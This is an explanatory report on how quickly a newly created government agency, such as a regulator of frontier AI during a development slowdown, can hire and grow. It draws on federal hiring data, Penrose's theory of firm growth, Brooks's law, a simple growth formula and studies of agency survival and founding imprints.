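# How fast a newly created government agency can grow, and what that means for an AI regulator

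## What agency growth means and how a government hires

A new government agency exists at first only in a law or an executive order, and it grows by acquiring staff, managers and working routines. Some proposals would slow the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at any given time) so that governments can build up the means to oversee it. Public administration has a long record of new agencies, which can help estimate how large and competent a regulator could become if such a slowdown lasted a year or two. Official statistics measure an agency's size much better than its competence.

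### Measuring growth

Headcount is the number of people an agency employs on a given date. Budgets instead count full-time equivalents (FTEs), which measure paid working time over a year, so two people who each work half the year make one FTE. A budget also shows how many FTEs an agency may employ, which can be well above the number it actually employs. President Trump's April 2026 budget proposal would authorise a small rise in federal FTEs for 2027, but The Straits Times' *A year after DOGE, Trump administration is quietly hiring again* cautions that such numbers are not directly comparable with actual employment.

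Neither unit measures how much work an agency can do. Effective capacity does. It is the work the agency can do, counted in fully trained staff, after subtracting the time spent training newcomers. Suppose an agency with 100 trained people hires 50 more, and each newcomer at first does half the work of a trained colleague and takes up a fifth of an experienced person's time. Headcount is now 150, but effective capacity is 100 + 25 − 10 = 115. If the newcomers can do nothing useful in their first months, effective capacity is 90, which is less than before the agency hired them. The numbers are invented, but hiring clearly adds less to effective capacity than to headcount at first, and a simple formula can turn this effect into a limit on growth.

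Gross hires also differ from net growth. *Getting started*, a guide to workforce data from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's central personnel agency, defines accessions as new hires, transfers and rehires, and separations as retirements, resignations, terminations and deaths. Net growth is accessions minus separations, and it can be negative in a year of heavy recruiting. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that about 127,000 people joined the federal government in 2025 and nearly 378,000 left, a net loss of roughly 251,000. Most of that loss came from deliberate cuts, but new recruits leave in ordinary years too. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024), 33,802 federal employees quit in fiscal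 year 2023 with less than a year of service, and their agencies lost the training that colleagues had spent time giving them.

Percentage growth rates can mislead when an agency is young. An agency that goes from 10 staff to 100 has grown by 900 per cent, and one that goes from 1,000 to 1,090 has grown by 9 per cent, but both have added 90 people. The recruiting work is about the same. The training work is very different, because the small agency has nine newcomers for every existing employee, while the large one has about eleven existing employees for every newcomer. Growth of several hundred per cent in an agency's first year therefore mostly reflects its small starting size, and doesn't show how fast an agency of several hundred people could grow in its third year.

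### Three ways to found an agency

How quickly a new agency reaches a given headcount depends first on where its staff come from. A government can fill every post from outside, transfer existing staff or whole units from other agencies, or transfer a core of existing staff and hire around it. The United States has done all three. The Transportation Security Administration recruited its airport screeners on the open labour market after the attacks of September 2001. The Department of Homeland Security was formed in 2003 mainly from existing agencies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created after the 2008 financial crisis, combined staff from older bank regulators with new recruits.

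Governments seem to form most agencies by combining existing units rather than hiring from scratch. Kelly's *Paths to an AI Agency* reached this conclusion after tracing the origins of four US bodies in detail and nine more in outline. The evidence is light, because Kelly did the work in four weeks for a course on AI governance. But the tendency is easy to understand, since a transfer can give an agency thousands of staff on its first day. Transfers add no one to the government as a whole, however, and OPM's accessions include them, so a large intake at a new agency may only mean that people have moved between government employers.

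An AI regulator would find few technical experts to transfer from existing agencies. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, found pockets of AI security expertise in the US government, for instance at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the national laboratories, but described these teams as typically small and overextended. Most people with the relevant skills work for companies, universities and nonprofits. A regulator could inherit lawyers, inspectors and administrators from elsewhere in government, but it would have to hire or borrow most of its technical staff.

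### The steps of a federal hire

A US federal agency needs legal authority and money before it can hire. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) sets out the rules for the competitive service, which covers most federal employees. By statute, an agency may employ as many people as Congress appropriates money for each year. The President can restrict hiring further. In January 2025 President Trump froze civilian hiring, with exceptions for immigration enforcement, national security and public safety, and he later extended the freeze twice. His October 2025 order required every agency to set up a strategic hiring committee, which must approve each vacancy before the agency creates or fills it. Under OPM's *Guidance on Agency Leadership Involvement in Implementing the Merit Hiring Plan* (2026), agency leaders must also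 draw up a hiring plan at the start of each fiscal year and again every quarter. A new regulator could therefore have a statute and a budget but still lack permission to hire anyone.

The agency next writes a job description, based on an analysis of the post's tasks and the knowledge, skills and abilities they require. An established agency can often reuse an old analysis for a post it fills regularly, but a post unlike any other in the agency needs a new one, as most technical posts at a new AI regulator would. OPM is writing standard descriptions for the most common federal occupations, which should help the regulator hire accountants and personnel officers, but probably not evaluators of frontier models.

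The agency then advertises the post on USAJOBS, the government's jobs site. After the closing date, its personnel staff check applicants' eligibility, which in most cases includes US citizenship, and then their qualifications. Since May 2025, agencies have needed OPM's permission to rank candidates by self-assessment, and every competitive hire must include at least one technical or alternative assessment. Before the change, the Federation of American Scientists reported that 90 per cent of competitive announcements open to the public relied solely on a questionnaire in which applicants rated themselves and a review of their résumés by personnel staff. The new rules should improve selection, but they also add work, and for scarce skills the agency needs an employee or contractor who can set and mark the test.

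The hiring official interviews candidates from the best-ranked group and picks one, with wide discretion over how many to interview and how many times. If the candidate accepts the agency's offer, a background check follows, and for some posts an investigation for a security clearance, which is formal permission to see classified information. The recruit then starts work, usually on probation for the first year or two, when the agency can dismiss them more easily than permanent staff. Probation gives specialists with secure jobs in industry one more reason to stay there. Even people who have already worked elsewhere in government may have to repeat it. Jacqueline Simon, policy director of the largest federal employees' union, told The Straits Times that staff who lost their jobs in 2025 could apply again but would be back on probation.

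### How long a hire takes

The latest official average time to hire is 101 days, for fiscal 2024. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) uses that figure as its baseline and sets a target of 80 days for fiscal 2026 and 2027. The methods, listed in the government's *Merit Hiring Fact Sheet* (2025), are quicker background checks, standing pools of candidates, and lists of qualified applicants that several agencies can share. Past efforts give little reason for confidence. According to FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*, the average was 101.2 days in fiscal 2023, a day longer than in 2022 and four days longer than in 2021, even though OPM had been trying to reduce it.

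For a new agency, 101 days is probably too low an estimate of hiring time. OPM's *Time-to-Hire data* cover 24 large agencies and count calendar days from the validation of a manager's hiring need to the recruit's first day. All 24 agencies already have personnel offices. The count excludes the time a new agency spends getting its appropriation, setting up a personnel office and winning approval for its posts. Time-to-hire figures also depend on accurate records. *The watchdog gets watched* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that GAO's inspector general had found GAO leaving certain data out of its time-to-hire calculations and using inconsistent start dates.

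The Federation of American Scientists splits the 101 days into 55 from the request to hire to an accepted offer and 46 from acceptance to the first day. Private employers took an average of 63.5 days to fill a post in 2025, according to data from the recruiting software firm Employ, reported by HR Dive. If "fill" there means an accepted offer, the federal government is no slower than private employers to choose people, but it is slower to let them start. The comparison is rough because Employ's data come from sectors such as retail and hospitality as well as software.

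Security clearances can greatly lengthen the wait between accepting a job and starting it. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that a Secret clearance takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to "sensitive compartmented information", a category of intelligence under extra controls, takes at least six months and often closer to a year or more. Foreign citizens, who make up a significant part of the AI workforce in America, cannot get a clearance at all. The institute also found that even expedited hiring authorities, including the legal routes for borrowing outside experts, routinely take three to six months.

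An evaluator who needs Top Secret access would take about eight to fourteen months to hire, counting 55 days to an accepted offer and six to twelve months for the clearance. In a one-year slowdown, that person might arrive just as it ended. Many posts at a regulator would need no clearance, and an interim clearance can take several months off the wait. But the estimate assumes that an agency finds a frontier AI specialist as quickly as it finds the average federal employee, which is optimistic. The US Tech Force, a recent scheme to bring about 1,000 engineers into government, suggests how long the start can take even with political support. It was public by late 2025, and its first recruit started in May 2026, according to WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026).

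An agency's capacity to hire depends on its personnel staff. The *2025 Report to Congress* (2026) of the CHCO Council, the council of federal personnel chiefs, found that nearly half the council's members had been in their roles for less than a year as of January 2026. In fiscal 2024, about a quarter of hiring managers did not know about the flexibilities the law already gave them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A new agency's first personnel officers would have to learn the rules while applying them.

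UK government departments do their own hiring and must generally appoint on merit after fair and open competition. Exceptions include temporary appointments of up to two years. Most UK posts are open to Irish and Commonwealth citizens, though security vetting can still exclude or delay them. The EU selects its permanent officials mainly through central competitions. Successful candidates go on a reserve list, from which the institutions choose. EU bodies that need people sooner hire temporary and contract staff through separate procedures. Both systems can therefore hire fixed-term staff faster than permanent staff, but they lose many of them when their terms end.

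### Standardised jobs and specialists

An average over all federal hires combines people hired for standardised jobs with specialists. Many applicants can learn a standardised job, such as airport screening, in weeks from a common course. Specialists, such as evaluators of frontier AI models, have scarce skills that take years to acquire and are hard for a non-specialist to judge.

With enough money and urgency, an agency can fill standardised jobs quickly, because it can advertise widely, test thousands of applicants in the same way and run more courses at once. Specialists are harder to hire quickly. The pool is small, and a course of a few weeks can't enlarge it. Hiring managers also often lack the technical knowledge to assess candidates quickly, as the Institute for Law & AI observes. A new agency therefore needs a few good specialists before it can reliably choose more, and those few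 will spend part of their time on interviews instead of the work they were hired to do. So very fast growth in a screening workforce is weak evidence of how fast a body of AI evaluators could grow. It may be a better guide to how fast the regulator could hire clerical and support staff.

### What the evidence can support

No government has built a large AI regulator during a slowdown, so all the evidence is indirect. Theory and simple models explain why growth should have a limit, but their results depend on values that researchers have seldom measured in government, such as how long a new hire takes to become useful. Studies of companies have large samples, but companies can raise pay and dismiss staff more freely than agencies can, and samples of fast-growing companies tend to leave out those that later failed.

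Audits of past agencies are closer to the case and detailed, but auditors look where they expect trouble and rarely have a similar, slower-growing agency for comparison. Even when an audit establishes that training fell short in a year of rapid hiring, it can't easily establish that slower hiring would have prevented this. Workforce statistics are less biased, but they count people and days, not the quality of the work. The government AI bodies founded since 2023 most closely resemble the future regulator, though they are few, young and small, and much of what outsiders know about their staffing comes from the bodies themselves.

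## Why experienced staff limit the rate of growth

Theories of how fast organisations can grow usually start from *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), by the economist Edith Penrose. She was more interested in how quickly companies grow than in how large they become. Her central claim was that the main obstacle to faster growth is usually a shortage of managers who already know the company.

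### Penrose's argument

Expansion takes planning. When a company opens a new division, someone has to decide what the division will do, who will run it and how its work will fit with the rest of the company. Penrose argued that managers with experience inside the company must "at least know and approve" such plans, even if they leave the details to others. *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries* (Tan and Mahoney, 2007) explains how the rest of her argument follows from this requirement.

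Managers can gain experience inside a company only by working there. A recruit may have run a similar division elsewhere but has never worked with these colleagues, and managers are useful partly because they have learned to work as a team. The company's way of making decisions is also too complex to set out in a manual, so the recruit has to learn it by working beside people who already know it.

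Experienced staff have to spend time teaching new staff. Mahoney's lecture slides, *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*, summarize Penrose's point that a company needs its existing managers even to greet new ones, let alone to install and instruct them. The number of managers it has today therefore limits how many it can add this year. If it adds more anyway, people must run the company together before they have enough shared experience to do it well, and efficiency falls.

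Managers who are busy with expansion have little time to train new ones, so the company starts the next year with fewer experienced managers than its new size requires, and its growth stalls. Economists call this the Penrose effect. Tan and Mahoney (2005), in *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, found signs of it among Japanese companies in US industries where know-how was hard to write down.

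However, the limit rises over time as managers finish their planning, handling recurring problems becomes routine, and last year's recruits begin to manage others. Penrose's theory therefore implies a limit on growth in any one year, but not on eventual size. An agency that can absorb 50 people this year may be able to absorb 80 next year if the first 50 have learned the job.

This problem is probably worse for agencies than for Penrose's companies. A company chooses how fast it expands, and one with foresight slows down after a spurt. Congress or a minister usually sets an agency's target and deadline, and may not know how much time the agency's managers have to spare. An agency that slows down can also lose money it hasn't spent by the end of the fiscal year.

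### Why money cannot replace time

Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, gave a more general reason why a larger budget doesn't remove the limit. They distinguished flows, which a company can change at once, from stocks, which it can only build up over time. They compared a company's know-how to the water in a bathtub, with research spending as the water coming from the tap and a leak as knowledge going out of date. For an agency, the budget and the hiring rate are flows. The experience of its staff is a stock, so it takes time to build, and resignations reduce it.

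Building know-how faster also takes more resources for the same result. Dierickx and Cool called this time compression diseconomies. Their example is an MBA student, who may not learn as much in one year as in two, even if the school doubles everything except the time. Likewise, a company that doubles its rate of research spending for half the time usually gains less know-how than one that spends steadily over the whole period. This is the law of diminishing returns, with time as the fixed input. A trainee inspector who needs to follow a full annual cycle of company reports can't follow two cycles in a year, however many instructors the agency hires.

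Dierickx and Cool's theory was meant to explain why rivals can't quickly copy a successful company, and they acknowledged that many assets don't build up in the way it describes. They distinguished general labour, which companies can hire in a market, from skills specific to one company, which its staff learn on the job. Similarly, an agency can hire someone who knows statistics, but it then has to teach that person its legal powers, its open cases and whom to ask about them. Barney, whose work on such markets Dierickx and Cool had criticised, replied in *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (1989) that their idea extends his model rather than limiting it. The two ideas are compatible for an agency, which needs both skills it can buy and skills it has to build.

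Dierickx and Cool also observed that know-how can make further know-how easier to acquire, so an organisation that starts with little struggles to catch up, and a new agency starts with almost none. *Diseconomies of Time Compression* (Costa, Cool and Dierickx, 2018) later listed "absorption constraints" among the reasons that hurrying raises costs. In a young agency, the tightest of these constraints is probably how much time the few people who can teach have available.

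### Brooks's law

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks (1975) reached a similar conclusion from large software projects such as IBM's OS/360, an operating system that more than 1,000 people worked on at its peak. What he named Brooks's law states that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later".

Brooks gave two causes. First, each newcomer needs training in the technology, the project's goals, its strategy and the plan of work, and the effort this takes rises in proportion to the number of newcomers. Second, people have to coordinate with one another. If everyone must deal with everyone else, n people form n(n−1)/2 pairs, so doubling a large staff roughly quadruples the number of pairs. For example, 100 people form 4,950 pairs and 200 people form 19,900.

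In his example, a manager gives three people four months to do 12 person-months of work. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months then remain, with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, while the other two complete two person-months of work. That leaves seven person-months of work for five people, with one month left.

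On these figures the larger team would need another 1.4 months, while the original three people would have needed two months on their own. Training time alone therefore makes the extra people less useful than the manager hoped, but they still save some time. Brooks concluded that the project would finish as late as if nobody had been added, because the team also has to divide the work again among five people, loses some of the work it has already done and spends longer on testing.

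An agency can greatly reduce the communication needed by dividing its staff into teams. If 200 people work in 20 teams of ten, each team has 45 internal links and the 20 team leaders have 190 among themselves. That makes 1,090 links, compared with 19,900 if everyone communicates with everyone else. But the agency then needs 20 leaders who understand enough of one another's work to coordinate it, and Penrose thought a growing organisation would lack experienced managers.

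A late project may end before its newcomers have contributed enough to make up for the time spent training them, whereas a permanent agency has years to benefit from their work. An agency that must be ready by the end of a one-year slowdown is closer to the late project. Brooks said he was "oversimplifying outrageously", and he exempted work that people can divide without talking to one another, such as reaping wheat.

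### A formula for the limit

Penrose and Brooks both describe a limit on how many newcomers existing managers and experienced staff can select, train and supervise in a year. That limit can be called managerial absorptive capacity. On its own, "absorptive capacity" usually has the meaning Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave it in 1990, which is a company's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. Ten excellent researchers may have plenty of that ability but no time to supervise a recruit.

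A simple formula connects managerial absorptive capacity to growth. Suppose an agency has N trained staff, a share *a* of them leaves during the year, and each person who remains can bring *k* newcomers to full work by the end of it. Next year's staff is then

N(1 − a)(1 + k).

If 10 per cent of staff leave (a = 0.1) and every two remaining people train one newcomer (k = 0.5), an agency of 100 grows by 35 per cent, to 135. If each remaining person trains one newcomer (k = 1), it grows by 80 per cent, to 180. These and the other values in the table are illustrative.

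| Share leaving each year | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +12.5% | +35% | +80% |
| 20% | 0% | +20% | +60% |
| 30% | −12.5% | +5% | +40% |

Each departure slows growth in two ways, because the agency loses both a worker and a teacher. When a fifth of the staff leave and k is 0.25, the newly trained staff only replace those who left. Newcomers who resign before they finish learning also slow growth, since k counts only those who finish. If a fifth of newcomers resign early, a k of 0.5 falls to 0.4. With 10 per cent of trained staff leaving, the agency then grows by 26 per cent instead of 35.

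The value of k depends on how much teaching each newcomer needs and how much time the staff can give. If a newcomer takes up a quarter of a trained person's time for a year, every remaining employee must spend an eighth of their time teaching to reach k = 0.5, and a quarter to reach k = 1. Some employees can't or shouldn't teach. If only a third of them teach, each must spend three-eighths of their time on it to reach k = 0.5.

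The formula is also optimistic in assuming that every newcomer can teach after one year. Suppose newcomers can do the work in their second year but can't teach until their third. With 10 per cent of staff leaving each year and k = 0.5, an agency of 100 experienced people still reaches 135 after one year, but only 162 after two and about 200 after three, compared with 182 and 246 under the basic formula. Growth falls from 35 per cent in the first year to 20 per cent in the second because a third of the staff can't yet train anyone. This delay is enough to produce the slowdown that Penrose predicted.

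An agency with no staff can't grow under this formula, so its first trained people must come from elsewhere. At 35 per cent growth a year, a founding group of 20 takes nearly 11 years to reach 500, and a founding group of 100 takes between five and six.

### Onboarding drag

The formula counts staff at the end of the year but leaves out how much work they do during it. Onboarding drag is the output an agency loses while newcomers learn and experienced staff teach them. An agency of 100 trained staff that loses 10 people in a year must hire 110 to double in size. If the average newcomer does 40 per cent of a trained person's work in the first year and takes up 25 per cent of a trained person's time, each newcomer adds a net 15 per cent. The agency's effective capacity is then 90 + 110 × 0.15 = 106.5 trained staff, so it does 6.5 per cent more work with twice the headcount.

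These numbers are also illustrative, and fairly favourable to the agency. The 110 newcomers need 27.5 person-years of teaching, which is about 31 per cent of the time of the 90 people who stayed. If those 90 can't spare that much time, some newcomers will end the year only partly trained.

If everyone finishes learning and the agency stops hiring, it has 180 trained people a year later, after another 10 per cent have left. In that case, the drag was temporary and the agency gained a lot of capacity. If the agency doubles again instead, 20 of its 200 staff leave and 220 join, and its effective capacity is 180 + 220 × 0.15 = 213 for a headcount of 400. As long as an agency keeps doubling, its effective capacity is little more than half its headcount.

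Effective capacity depends heavily on how long newcomers take to learn. If a newcomer's output rises steadily from zero to full over 15 months, it averages 40 per cent in the first 12, as in the example. If the rise takes two years, the first-year average is 25 per cent, which only makes up for the work lost to teaching, and effective capacity stays at 90. If it takes three years, effective capacity falls to about 81, so the agency does almost a fifth less work in the year it doubles than it did before.

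There are few measurements of how long people take to learn expert regulatory work. Brooks assumes one month of training in an example, but that month covers a single task in a trade the recruits already know. An agency could collect better figures by recording how long each newcomer takes to first complete a case that a supervisor doesn't have to correct.

The time experienced staff spend teaching can also reduce quality before it reduces output. In *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, Oliva and Sterman (2001) looked for the causes of falling service quality in features of services that much regulatory work shares, such as intangibility and dependence on labour. An evaluator who spends a third of her week teaching can still finish the usual number of reports if she works longer hours or checks less, and a manager who counts reports may not notice which she has done.

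### What raises the limit

One way an agency can raise k is to hire experienced managers from outside. Penrose's objection to outsiders is weaker in a new agency, where nobody has inside experience yet. Managers who have already worked together elsewhere are even more useful, because they bring some of the teamwork with them. Tan and Mahoney found that Japanese companies were better able to keep growing in the United States if they had sent more expatriates, meaning experienced staff from head office, to the new operation. They explain that expatriates know how the parent company works and have time to teach local recruits.

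The government equivalent is a group of staff transferred from an established regulator. For an AI regulator, this would work much better for lawyers and inspectors than for model evaluators. The older agency would also lose some of the experienced staff who train its own recruits.

Simpler tasks raise k because newcomers have less to learn. A regulator could have new staff log company filings, check that they are complete or run a fixed set of tests. It couldn't simplify the task of judging whether an unexpected test result points to a dangerous capability. For work like this, Brooks favoured a proposal by Harlan Mills, who compared a programming team to a surgical team. One expert does the critical work, a deputy acts as adviser and understudy, and others handle administration, editing, tools and testing. A regulator could copy this arrangement fairly easily, since support staff are easier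 to find than specialists, but it raises k only if the experts use some of the time it frees up to teach.

A shared course lets one instructor teach many people at once. If a course cut the teaching each newcomer needs from 25 to 10 per cent of a trained person's time, effective capacity in the doubling example would be 123 instead of 106.5. An agency whose staff spent an eighth of their time on teaching could raise k from 0.5 to 1.25, which is enough for the agency to double in a year even if 10 per cent of its staff left. Recruitment would then probably limit growth more than teaching does.

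A regulator could teach its legal powers, security rules and inspection procedures in common courses, and could borrow much of the material from older agencies. Ready-made routines also help. Tan and Mahoney found that companies with more experience at home coped better with expansion abroad, and attributed this to tested procedures that new staff could follow without taking up managers' time. A course in evaluating frontier models is harder to produce, because the same scarce specialists would have to write it and revise it as the models changed.

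Uncertainty, by contrast, lowers k. Tan and Mahoney argued that in an unpredictable market managers spend more time working out what their decisions have achieved, so they have less time to teach, and recruits find it harder to learn from experience. An AI regulator's evaluators would start in such conditions, because governments have little experience of which inspections of frontier models find real problems. The regulator's k is therefore likely to be lower for evaluators than for lawyers or clerks, and using an average for all staff would make it seem able to examine a model sooner than it could.

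## Why new organisations fail more often and keep their early habits

The growth formula assumes that experienced staff already know how to do the work they teach. In an agency's first months they often don't, because nobody has held those jobs before. In *Social structure and organizations* (1965, reprinted in 2000), the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe gave this as one reason new organisations fail more often than old ones. He called this higher risk the "liability of newness".

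### Stinchcombe's argument

In an established organisation, someone who leaves a job can show the next person how to do it. In a new organisation, no one has held the jobs before, so staff must bring the skills from elsewhere or learn by trial and error. According to *Liability of Newness*, Stinchcombe attributed early failures mainly to this lack of "learning experience", and thought it applied especially to new types of organisation. An AI regulator would have few existing bodies to copy, unlike a new tax office, which can copy the one in the next city.

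New organisations also have to invent their routines. Staff must decide who signs off a report, which cases go to the lawyers and what earns a promotion. Until they settle these things, two teams may do the same task while another task goes undone. Stinchcombe wrote that this process causes worry and conflict as well as lost time.

Most people in a new organisation are strangers to one another and have to rely on their colleagues before they know who is reliable. They also lack stable relationships with outsiders. An experienced bank examiner knows whom to call at a bank and how much to trust the answer, but a new regulator's staff must learn this company by company. Aldrich and Yang (2012), in *What Did Stinchcombe Really Mean?*, add that new organisations must gather resources quickly, often in difficult conditions.

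Penrose's limit applies only to organisations that are growing, but Stinchcombe's problems would affect any new agency, even one that hired nobody after its first day. Fast growth makes them worse. Twenty founders can get to know one another in a few months, but if they hire 200 people in a year, most of the staff will still be strangers to one another. Transferring a whole unit from another agency avoids some of this.

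Stinchcombe's definition of an organisation excluded arrangements "built up on the spur of the moment" for a short-run purpose. He counted a political party, for example, but not a candidate's campaign committee. His argument therefore fits a regulator meant to outlast a slowdown better than a task force that would disband when the slowdown ended.

### Founding imprints

Stinchcombe also noticed that organisations often keep the form they had at their founding, even when people try to change it (Talking About Organizations, *Social Structure & Organizations*). Later researchers called this imprinting. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik reviewed their work in 2013 and defined imprinting as a process in which an organisation takes on features of its surroundings during a short sensitive period and keeps them after the surroundings have changed. A feature acquired this way at the start is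 a founding imprint.

The surroundings that leave an imprint include regulations, economic conditions and the technology available at the time, according to Marquis (2019) in *Theorizing Historical Processes*. He adds that some imprints have lasted for hundreds of years, and that an organisation can acquire new ones during a major transition, such as a company's first sale of shares to the public. An agency's move from temporary to permanent status might be such a transition, and so a good time to revise its early rules.

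Stinchcombe suggested three reasons why an old form might last. It may still be the most efficient one, people who benefit from it may defend it, or the organisation may have no competitor that forces it to change. The third reason applies strongly to regulators, because the companies they oversee can't leave a slow regulator for a faster one.

Replacing the founders doesn't necessarily remove the imprint. *Historicizing Imprinting* describes founding features that outlasted growth, changes of management and entry into new industries. In *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips traced how early characteristics developed in a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. New agencies are in a similar situation, since they often begin under acting heads. This evidence shows that imprints can last, but not how often they do, because a history that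 starts from a surviving feature can't show how many others disappeared.

### Age and survival outside government

In 1983, John Freeman, Glenn Carroll and Michael Hannan tested the liability of newness on American labour unions, semiconductor manufacturers and newspaper publishers. They found that death rates fell with age in all three groups, though the pattern differed between organisations that dissolved and those that merged into another. Young organisations are usually small, and small ones die more often, but size didn't fully explain the effect of age. In their 1990 review of this research, Singh and Lumsden treat smallness and founding conditions as separate explanations of mortality.

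The death rate among a group of organisations can fall as they age even if none of them becomes safer, because the weakest tend to die first. Suppose half of 100 new organisations have a 20 per cent chance of dying each year and the other half have a 2 per cent chance. In the first year, 11 per cent of the whole group die. By the sixth year most of the weak ones have gone, and the death rate among those remaining is about 7 per cent. If this is what happens to agencies, a badly designed one can't be expected to improve just by surviving.

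In 1990, Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler reported that the risk of failure among West German businesses instead started low, rose to a peak and then fell. A year later, Mark Fichman and Daniel Levinthal explained this pattern as a honeymoon. Many relationships begin with a stock of money, trust and goodwill that lets them survive poor early results, and the larger the stock, the longer the honeymoon lasts. A new agency usually has such a stock in its first appropriation and the support of the politicians who created it.

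### How long government agencies last

Herbert Kaufman, in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), examined the common belief that government agencies almost never close. He found that only 27 of the bodies inside US executive departments in 1923, about 15 per cent, had closed by 1973. But his comparison missed agencies that were both founded and closed between those years. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that this made agencies look more durable than they were.

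Lewis instead took the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 from the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, leaving out advisory, research and some other bodies. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis gives the share as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) reanalysed an updated version of these data, leaving out agencies that Congress or the President had meant to be temporary. The median agency in that sample survived for 12 years.

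*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) followed the 63 federal bodies founded in 1933–36, during Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Only 16 still existed in 2007. These studies differ in their samples and in what they count as a death.

| Study | Bodies | Share that died | What counts as a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | Bodies in executive departments in 1923 | 15% by 1973 | The body no longer has an unbroken organisational boundary |
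| Lewis | 426 created in 1946–97 | 59% by 1997 | Abolition with all functions, or a change of name, location and function together |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 created in 1946–97 | 57% by 1997 | The manual lists the agency as ended, and its name, functions, staff and organisation have changed |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 created in 1933–36 | 75% by 2007 | Abolition, merger or split, but not a new name with some new functions |

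Lewis's definition of agency death covers closures with very different effects. In 1995, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission but gave its remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. Congress also abolished the Bureau of Mines that year, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs and most of the bureau's work ended.

Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) found in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* that researchers interested in political control tend to count more changes as deaths than those interested in the organisations themselves. Greasley and Hanretty counted even a change of name as a death, and 58 per cent of the UK bodies they studied "died" within 23 years. A high death rate may therefore mostly reflect how often politicians reorganise public bodies. The same caution applies to Glor's (2013) comparison of published studies, which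 found higher average mortality in the US federal government than among private companies.

Kuipers and colleagues would study the transitions organisations go through instead of describing them as living or dying. That would be more useful for judging an AI regulator, since a merger that kept the regulator's evaluators, legal powers and open cases would do much less damage than one that scattered them.

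### When the risk peaks

Carpenter and Lewis found that the chance of a surviving agency ending in a given year started low, peaked when the agency was about five years old and then mostly fell. A second rise at 28 years may reflect how few agencies were that old. Their finding contradicts the political scientist Anthony Downs, who argued in 1967 that agencies are in most danger just after their creation, before they have won allies.

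Their explanation is that politicians learn about agencies from rare events, such as scandals or disasters. A single event may be bad luck, and closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians wait for more evidence. After several years they can identify the worst agencies, but they may never have enough reason to close agencies with few failures. Carpenter and Lewis also found fewer terminations when the budget deficit was high, which fits their view that closure costs money at first.

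The five-year peak remained after the study accounted for changes in which party held power. The reason for the peak is less certain, because the study didn't test whether closures followed scandals and couldn't rule out that politicians were reacting to rising operating costs.

An agency is also more likely to end when its political opponents take power. Lewis found that the risk was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. The risk more than tripled when control of both the White House and Congress passed from one party to the other. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

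Nineteen of the 63 New Deal bodies lasted five years or less, and 54 per cent lasted no more than 12. Political opponents can't have caused the early closures, since Democrats controlled the presidency and Congress throughout. Several bodies provided emergency relief, and Boin and colleagues think these lost their purpose as poverty and unemployment fell. An AI regulator founded only to manage a slowdown could lose its purpose in the same way.

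Boin and colleagues also found that some features protected organisations only after several years. Bodies outside the existing bureaucracy faced a higher risk than others for about five and a half years and a lower one afterwards. For bodies run by a board or commission, the change came after about six and a half years. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 63 cases from one unusual period, but they suggest that legal independence is a poor substitute for early competence. Boin and colleagues add that insulation can't save a young body widely seen as underperforming.

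### Newness in an agency that cannot go bankrupt

Stinchcombe's theory applies only partly to agencies. A company with no customers runs out of money, but an agency with a statute and an annual budget can do its job badly for years. In the UK, ministers have tended to close agencies that earlier ministers created, and agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than others. Survival is therefore weak evidence that a new agency has learned to do its job.

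An agency that hasn't learned its work may produce late reports, inconsistent decisions or inspections that miss serious problems. These failures are easy to overlook when the agency has no earlier record to compare against. An AI regulator could complete every evaluation on schedule in its first year without anyone knowing how many dangerous capabilities its staff had missed.

A young agency may also depend heavily on its first sponsors, and that dependence can continue long after the agency has matured. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many Republicans resented the office's expansion into subjects outside its original remit, such as health care, but this did little harm while Democrats held Congress. After Republicans took control, they abolished the office in 1995, when it still had not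 won enough support from their party.

Politicians can also weaken an agency without closing it, as they have done with recent cuts in Washington. Carpenter and Lewis did not count such cases, so their figures understate how often agencies lose the ability to act.

### How speed makes early habits last

A fast-growing agency may teach a poor routine to hundreds of people before anyone has checked whether it works. Suppose 20 founders write an inspection procedure in their first month, expecting to improve it later, and then hire 180 people within the year. Nine-tenths of the staff will then have learned the procedure as the normal way to do the job. Changing it would mean retraining 200 people instead of 20, while the founders are already busy teaching.

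Outsiders also adapt to early rules. If a regulator asks companies to report incidents on a particular form, they will build software and assign staff to fill it in. They may then oppose a better form because switching would cost them money. An agency with a statutory deadline, as the Transportation Security Administration had, may have to improvise such rules before it has the experience to choose well.

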